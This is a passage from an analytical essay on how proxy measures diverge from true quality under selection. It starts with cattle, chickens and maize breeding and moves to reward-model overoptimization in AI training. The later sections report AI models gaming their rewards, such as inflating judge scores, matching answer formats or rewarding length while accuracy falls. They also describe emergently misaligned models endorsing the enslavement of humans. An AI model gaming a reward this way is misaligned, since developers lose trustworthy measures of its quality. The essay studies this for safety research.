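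The decline isn't inevitable. Israel added fertility to its breeding goals in 2000, and the cows' breeding values for fertility then improved while milk protein continued to rise. But conception rates were still lower for cows born in 2018 than for those born in 1983, so something other than genes must also have reduced them. Meat chickens have a similar history. On the same modern diet, a 2001 breed weighed almost five times as much at eight weeks as a 1957 breed (Hill, 2010, *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation*). Selection for growth weakened the chickens' legs and made them less likely to survive, but leg strength and survival improved once breeders selected for them too.

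### How long the predictions last

Starting heritabilities and correlations are usually enough to predict the response to a few generations of selection, but Walsh (2016), in *Univariate and Multivariate Selection*, warns that they have essentially no power to predict the long-term response. Selection changes how common each gene variant is, which in turn changes the heritabilities and correlations.

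The formula has a mixed record in maize. At generation 65, researchers re-estimated the genetic variance and used it to predict the gain from one more round of selection. Their prediction was close to the average gain of the previous 65 generations. However, Leng (1961), in *Predicted and Actual Responses During Long-Term Selection for Chemical Composition in Maize*, found the formula unreliable even over ten generations. Of 24 such predictions, 14 were too high, 5 were too low and 5 were reasonably accurate.

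Selection can also produce a fairly steady gain while heritability and variation change greatly. The high-oil strain gained 0.22 percentage points of oil a generation at the start and 0.16 after generation 59, but the heritability calculated from its actual response fell from 0.50 to 0.08. The breeder's equation implies that the chosen ears were about 0.4 points above the strain's average at the start and about 2 points above it in the later period. The ears had come to vary much more in oil content, which largely made up for the lower heritability.

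Leng made more accurate predictions by considering where the kernel stores oil. Most of it is in the germ, so Leng used the data up to generation 40 to project the germ's size and oil content separately. For generation 60, this method gave 14.9 per cent oil in the high-oil strain. The usual formula gave 17.2, and the true figure was 14.8. The method was also more accurate for the low-oil strain. These two results are weak evidence, particularly as Leng already knew the true figures, but they support the idea that understanding a relationship helps to predict it outside the observed range.

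Genetic correlations can be stable for decades. In the Israeli herd, the correlation between protein and fertility was between −0.37 and −0.38 in each of three periods covering nearly 30 years. Still, one reason to expect such correlations to worsen is that variants that improve both traits spread first. Once every animal has them, the remaining variation comes mostly from variants that help one trait and harm the other.

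Stronger selection seems to speed up the change. In *Estimation of heritabilities and genetic correlations by time slices using predictivity*, Misztal and Gowane (2025) describe a commercial pig population under genomic selection, in which breeders choose parents by their DNA. Within a few years, the heritability of a growth trait halved, and the trait's negative correlation with a fitness trait became 50 per cent stronger. Studies from before genomic selection had found only slow changes.

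A correlation can even change sign. Thinner Holsteins once tended to have longer productive lives, because fat cows were turning their food into fat instead of milk. As yields rose, cows began to need reserves of fat to get through the months of heavy milking, and thinness became a disadvantage. The old correlation was accurate for the cows breeders had measured, but selection then produced cows with different needs.

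### From measures to concepts

Alexander (2018), in *The tails coming apart as metaphor for life*, applies the idea to the meanings of words. Scandinavian countries come out happiest when people rate their lives from worst to best, but Latin American countries lead when people report positive emotions, and African countries lead when they report meaning in their lives. Alexander argues that people learn the word "happy" from easy examples, such as a rich man with a loving family and a prisoner in constant pain. These examples don't determine how much weight to give each ingredient of happiness, so two people can learn slightly different concepts and notice the difference only when they compare countries such as Finland and Costa Rica.

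This part of the essay describes the same divergence as the earlier sections. Suppose happiness has two ingredients, A and B, with a correlation of 0.5. One judge weights them 0.6 and 0.4, and another reverses the weights. The judges' scores have a correlation of 0.97, and they agree about which of two randomly chosen countries is happier 93% of the time. But if the first judge picks the two happiest countries out of 150, the second agrees about their order only about 77% of the time.

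Alexander then extends the argument to morality. Nearly every moral system approves of charity and condemns stealing from the poor. But utilitarianism taken to an extreme might recommend turning all matter in the universe into nervous tissue that feels euphoria, which a religious believer would find abominable. Alexander doubts that diverging tails are still the right metaphor here, since someone with a very strong arm at least has a fairly strong grip. He prefers a map of train lines that share a track through the city and then run to opposite ends of the region.

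The doubt is justified, because the moral claim is about extrapolation. Someone would have to make a universe of euphoric tissue rather than choose it from a population of existing universes, and could make it extreme on one ingredient and terrible on another. If A is +10 and B is −10, the first judge's total is +2 and the second's is −2, so two people who almost always agreed now disagree about whether the result is good. In a bivariate normal population with a positive correlation, such a case would be even rarer than one at +10 on both, so we can't use the judges' agreement about ordinary cases to predict what they would think of it.

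Some readers have replied that the whole idea is just regression to the mean. That is largely right about expected scores in a fixed population, although it doesn't explain why different cases rank first on the two measures. It also doesn't cover the moral claim. Regression to the mean requires a population in which the two measures have a known relationship, and if they are positively correlated, a case at the top of one is still expected to be above average on the other. But a believer may find the utilitarian's ideal world abominable, not just slightly less good than expected.

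The blog post *Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"* raises a different objection, that Alexander assumes the correlations. Perhaps meaning and positive emotion are negatively correlated, since people often find meaning in struggle. The post quotes the head of a start-up who feels constant, crushing stress but loves the work, and war veterans who both loved and hated combat. Nobody can survey every possible way to live, so a writer can choose examples to fit either diagram.

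This is a fair criticism of Alexander's hand-drawn plots, though the post's own evidence for a negative correlation is a few anecdotes. The survey rankings do not show whether the correlation is positive or negative either, because different countries could lead on each measure in both cases. The moral claim depends less on a correlation, because it requires only that people's principles agree about the cases they have met and differ about some they could one day create.

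## How far the result carries over to AI systems trained on proxies

AI developers often use the same imperfect measure both to choose cases and to make them. For tasks whose answers a computer can't check, the measure is usually a reward model, a second AI model that scores each response. Developers train it on pairs of responses in which a person, or a stronger AI model, has marked the better one. Its score is the proxy, X, and the quality the developers want is Y.

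Reinforcement learning (RL) changes the language model step by step so that high-scoring responses become more likely, whereas best-of-n leaves the model unchanged and keeps the highest-scoring of n responses. To stop the model drifting too far during RL, developers often subtract from the score a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting one. The KL divergence is the average, over the trained model's responses, of the logarithm of how many times more likely training has made each one. If training rules out half of the starting model's responses and doubles the probability of the rest, the KL divergence is log 2, or about 0.69.

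### What a constant relationship predicts

Suppose X and Y are bivariate normal with correlation ρ across the starting model's responses. Best-of-n is then the same as hiring the top scorer on a test, and the chosen response has an expected Y of ρ × E[X(n)].

For RL, the highest average score within a KL budget comes from multiplying the probability of every response by e^(λX), then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. This turns the bell curve into e^(−x²/2 + λx), which is the same curve moved λ to the right. The move has a KL of λ²/2, so the budget allows λ = √(2·KL). Responses with equal scores keep their relative probabilities, so the average Y at each X is still ρX, and

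E[Y] = ρ√(2·KL).

Best-of-n also changes the distribution of responses, with a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n from the original distribution. The table compares best-of-n with ideal RL at the same KL divergence, for ρ = 0.5.

| n | KL | Best-of-n: average X | Best-of-n: average Y | Ideal RL: average X | Ideal RL: average Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 1.67 | 0.84 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 3.44 | 1.72 |
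| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 4.86 | 2.43 | 5.06 | 2.53 |

Doubling the improvement takes four times the KL, so the gains slow down, but they never reverse. RL can also go much further than sampling. A KL of 50 would move the average score to +10 SDs. Sampling would need about 10²³ responses to reach that level.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that the square root is also an upper bound. If the original model's true scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of σ, changing the model by a KL divergence of K can raise their average by at most σ√(2K), even with a perfect proxy.

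### The decline that Gao and colleagues found

The classic experiment is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements are expensive, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for the truth. They used its preferences to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimized GPT-3 models against those. With d = √KL, the true score followed

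d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

d(α − β log d) for RL.

A constant normal relationship predicts only the αd term, with α close to ρ√2 for best-of-n. The β term produces the decline. Under the best-of-n formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero when the KL is four times its value at the peak. Under the RL formula, the gain falls more gently, reaching zero at about 7.4 times the peak KL. Larger reward models had a smaller β. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

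The true score declined under best-of-n even though the model never changed, which shows that the decline doesn't require training. Every chosen response was one the starting model could already write, so the true score could fall only if average quality was already falling among the responses that scored highest on the proxy.

Gao and colleagues show that a normally distributed error independent of quality cannot cause this. They expect the main cause to be extremal Goodhart. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary responses that longer is better, then keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They did not test this explanation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the RL formula also fits methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model.

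### Newer measurements of selection

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) repeated the best-of-n experiment with 12,600 responses per prompt and small reward models trained on up to 80,000 comparisons. In some runs, the true score again rose and then fell as n grew. They call this pattern inevitable in the abstract, but their theorem also allows a steady rise, a steady fall, or a fall followed by a rise.

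The theorem that the curve has at most one turning point for any bounded true score is too strong. Suppose that responses are good if they fall between the 90th and 99th percentiles of the proxy or above the 99.99th, and bad otherwise. Best-of-n then picks a good response 9 per cent of the time at n = 1, 70 per cent at n = 30, 10 per cent at n = 1,000 and almost always at n = 100,000. The conclusion does hold for best-of-n if average quality has at most one turning point as the proxy rises.

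An imperfect proxy does not necessarily cause a decline. Whether it does depends on how its error relates to quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that adds the same constant to every score still ranks responses perfectly.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) identifies one harmful relationship between score and correctness. On a problem with a right answer, best-of-n succeeds if the highest-scoring right answer outscores the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and scores are normally distributed within each group, with a mean of 1 and an SD of 1 for right answers and a mean of 0 and an SD of 1.3 for wrong ones. With the same model throughout, best-of-n is right 50 per cent of the time at n = 1, about 71 per cent at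 n = 10, about 43 per cent at n = 10,000 and about 15 per cent at n = 1,000,000. When n is very large, the highest-scoring answer is usually wrong because wrong answers' scores vary more, just as the slow starters in an earlier example outnumbered the early stars at the very top.

Yano and colleagues looked for this pattern in 2,878 problem-model pairs. Each pair had 10,000 answers, which they scored with six reward models. Right answers scored higher on average, but wrong answers' scores often varied more, and for some pairs accuracy fell as n grew. The answers came from an older dataset, written partly by models such as Pythia-12B, so the results are better evidence about reward models than about today's language models.

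When a verifier only passes or fails answers, results tend to level off instead as more answers are drawn. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows that an imperfect verifier does almost as well as a perfect one on small samples, but stops improving on large ones. For example, if 1 per cent of answers are right, and the verifier passes 90 per cent of right answers and 1 per cent of wrong ones, only 48 per cent of the answers that pass are right. Drawing more answers doesn't change that share. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports human checks in which the more attempts a model needed before an answer passed, the more often the pass was a mistake.

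More training data for the reward model helps, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest true score each could reach with n up to 8,192. This score grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, as their theory predicts, although a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well for the smallest reward model. Their theory explains the slow growth better than the decline. In their proof that the predicted rate is achievable, the proxy is the expected true score given the comparisons, so it is already shrunk. Optimizing such a proxy harder may not raise the true score, but it can't lower it.

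### Newer measurements of training

Over-optimization also appears when developers train newer models. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on medical and scientific questions. The reward was the share of criteria on a list that an AI judge, GPT-4o mini, marked as satisfied. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the same responses to a separate set of questions.

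For the model with 8 billion parameters, both judges' scores on the medical questions rose until about step 240. The stronger judge's score then fell from 31 per cent to about 28, while the training judge's kept rising to 72. On the science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from a peak of 67.5 per cent to about 46 by step 600. A fixed bias in the stronger judge would not make its score fall while the other rose, though the stronger judge can also be wrong. Leaving out a random half of the criteria at each step reduced the fall on science from 21.5 points to 16.4.

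*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a similar failure in a model trained to search for answers. The model earned separate points for searching, citing sources and using the right format. The reward stayed at about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent.

In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model's accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50 per cent at step 15 to 33 per cent at step 45, as its reward rose. The logged KL of 0.007 is probably an average per token (a word or part of a word). A total KL of K can't change the probability of any outcome by more than √(K/2), which would be only 6 percentage points here. Over a response of 300 tokens, the KL would add up to about 2, so the result probably doesn't show that a tiny change to a model can do great harm.

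Training isn't always more vulnerable to a faulty verifier than selection is. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) tested both with the same faulty verifier, using a small model and school mathematics problems, and ran the training twice. The table shows what share of the gain from a perfect verifier each method kept with the faulty one.

| Fault in the verifier | Best-of-32 | RL |
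|---|---|---|
| 10% of verdicts reversed at random | 57% | 91% and 106% |
| Checks only the format of the answer | About 0% | 30% and 16% |

If 4 of 32 answers are right, reversing a tenth of the verdicts leaves about 3.6 right answers and 2.8 wrong ones marked as right, so selection often picks a wrong one. In training, these errors average out over thousands of verdicts, and the reward still favours right answers, which receive 0.9 on average while wrong ones receive 0.1. A reward model's errors don't average out in this way because they depend on the response. If it overrates long answers, it does so every time, and more training makes the model better at getting the undeserved reward. The format check has the same kind of persistent flaw, and Hou's model learned to produce the right format 97 per cent of the time while its accuracy improved much less.

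### Heavy-tailed error and the KL penalty

The formula ρ√(2·KL) also fails if the proxy's error has a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues prove that training can then increase reward without limit while barely increasing KL or true value.

To see how, pick a very high score, t. Make responses above t more likely, so that their total probability is c/t, and leave everything else nearly unchanged. Each of them scores more than t, so the average reward rises by at least about c. The KL is at most about

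(c/t) × log(1/P(S > t)).

For a heavy-tailed score, log(1/P(S > t)) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as t rises. The table uses scores for which P(S > t) = 1/t³.

| Threshold (t) | New chance of a score above t | Gain in average reward | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 15 | 0.0003 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,500 | 0.034 |

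So a model that behaved normally 999 times in 1,000 could have an enormous average reward. If true value is normally distributed, its average can rise by at most σ√(2K), which is 0.02 SDs in the second row and 0.26 in the third. This limit holds whether or not the error is independent of true value.

With normal scores, log(1/P(S > t)) is about t²/2, so the KL of the same trick grows with t and the trick does not help. The best strategy is again to multiply probabilities by e^(λS). Since S = V + E, this factor is e^(λV) × e^(λE). If V and E are independent, the distribution of V shifts exactly as it would if the developers had optimized V directly with the same λ. Part of the KL budget goes to raising E, but V still rises.

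Kwa and colleagues state this result for every light-tailed error, but it holds only if the tail is lighter than any exponential. With a Laplace error of scale b, λ can't exceed 1/b, because the average of e^(λE) would be infinite. The average of a normal V then levels off at 1/b however large the KL budget is, as it did under selection.

To find out which case applies, they examined two reward models. On 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat, the scores of the Starling 7B reward model looked roughly normal. They also searched for text with extremely high scores. Using the best text they found 1 per cent of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average reward by only about 0.03, whereas with normal scores the same KL divergence could raise the average by about 5 SDs. These reward models therefore looked light-tailed, although 16,000 responses are too few to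 show much about scores beyond +4 SDs. Light-tailed scores suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

Kwa and colleagues therefore suspect that Gao and colleagues' decline came from errors that depend on true value. Newer training results support this suspicion. The reward in Yang and colleagues' experiment is a share of criteria, so it can't exceed 100 per cent or have a heavy tail, yet the true score still fell. The evidence on the tails of newer reward models is less clear. Yano and colleagues found that the scores fit standard extreme-value distributions reasonably well, but that family includes both heavy and light tails. They also point out that a heavy tail is harmless if it comes from the right answers.

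### Do a model's traits reach extremes together?

The essay *Why the tails (sometimes) don’t come apart* argues that extremes in different traits can occur together. Its main example is Arnold Schwarzenegger, who was a champion bodybuilder, film star, governor and property millionaire. The essay counts about 50 people who have reached the top in two unrelated fields, when we would expect about one if success in each field were independent, and argues that each success made the next more likely. If an AI model's good traits are linked in a similar way, training it to be very helpful might also make it very honest and more willing to accept correction.

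The human examples do not establish that extremes coincide. If two talents had a constant correlation of 0.25, people in the top 100,000 of 8 billion on both would be about 50 times as common as under independence, even though λ would be zero. The essay's counts for three and four fields are further from independence, but we can't tell from a handful of people picked for their fame which kind of dependence produced those counts.

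The essay draws on several findings about language models:

- Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines 37 benchmarks into one scale.
- Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that traits such as flattery and self-preservation vary together across more than 150 tests.
- Anthropic's research on "persona vectors" found that traits such as flattery correspond to single directions in a model's internal activity.

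The first two are ordinary correlations. If two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.9 across 100 models, the same model will lead on both only about half the time. The third suggests a shared cause, but a shared cause plus independent influences can produce a bivariate normal distribution, in which extreme values of the two variables coincide less often the more extreme they are.

Emergent misalignment is stronger evidence because it involves changing a model. When researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code, it began to give malicious advice on unrelated subjects and to say that AI should enslave humans. According to the essay, a 2025 study found similar effects when a model learned to cheat on real coding tasks. So training on one behaviour can change whatever causes several others. This answers the previous section's objection that changing X directly may not change the common cause of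 X and Y.

The finding still doesn't show what happens at extremes. Several traits moved in the same direction, but they might not have kept moving together as training went on. Yang and colleagues' two judges also agreed at first, and an observer who stopped at step 240 would have concluded that the training reward and true quality rise together. The direction of the link matters too, as the essay says. More helpfulness could bring more honesty or more flattery.

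The essay leaves open how likely a model is to accept correction when its helpfulness or reward is extremely high, and whether that chance stays high, falls or reverses under stronger optimization. To find out, researchers would have to train models to several levels of reward, including very high ones, and test their honesty and willingness to accept correction at each level.

### What carries over, and how to check

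For a fixed model, most of the statistics of selection carry over. The expected quality of a best-of-n response is an average of the quality found at each proxy score, however quality varies with the score. A developer who grades several thousand responses can therefore predict the results of best-of-n for n up to the hundreds or low thousands. Khalaf and colleagues use this to choose n. The prediction that gains slow down also holds up well, but the prediction that they never reverse does not, because it requires average quality to keep rising with the score, which often doesn't happen with real reward models.

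Under RL, √(2·KL) is still an upper bound, but ρ√(2·KL) is a poor prediction. Real training increases KL partly through changes unrelated to the score, and Gao and colleagues found that RL needed far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement. RL can also make responses common that the starting model would almost never write, and nobody can measure ρ among responses that don't appear in its samples.

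Researchers could test whether training has changed the relationship between score and quality or only exposed a bend that was already there. The derivation of ρ√(2·KL) assumes that responses with the same score have the same average quality before and after training. To check this, researchers could take responses from the starting model and from several stages of training, group them by proxy score, and measure their quality using human graders or known answers. If the trained model's responses are worse than the starting model's at the same score, training has changed the relationship. Gao and colleagues made a rougher version of this comparison. At equal average proxy scores, RL and best-of-n gave fairly similar true scores, and RL eventually reached a higher peak. This suggests much of the decline in their experiment was already present in the starting model, but their models were small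 by today's standards.

The correlation between score and quality would be a poor substitute for this test, because range restriction can bring it near zero even when the proxy is working, as in Majka and El-Mhamdi's benign case. *Better Call Reward* reports that the correlation stayed near zero during training, but the fall in accuracy is much better evidence that the legal model's training went wrong.

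Maier and colleagues argue that developers need a firm limit on optimization because nobody can locate in advance the point at which optimizing a proxy starts to do harm. The claim that nobody can locate this point is too strong for best-of-n, since Gao and colleagues predicted the curve well beyond their data, but it is more plausible for training. A developer can still notice the turning point soon after passing it by using a better measure of quality throughout training, as Yang and colleagues did, but only if that measure is reliable on the new responses.
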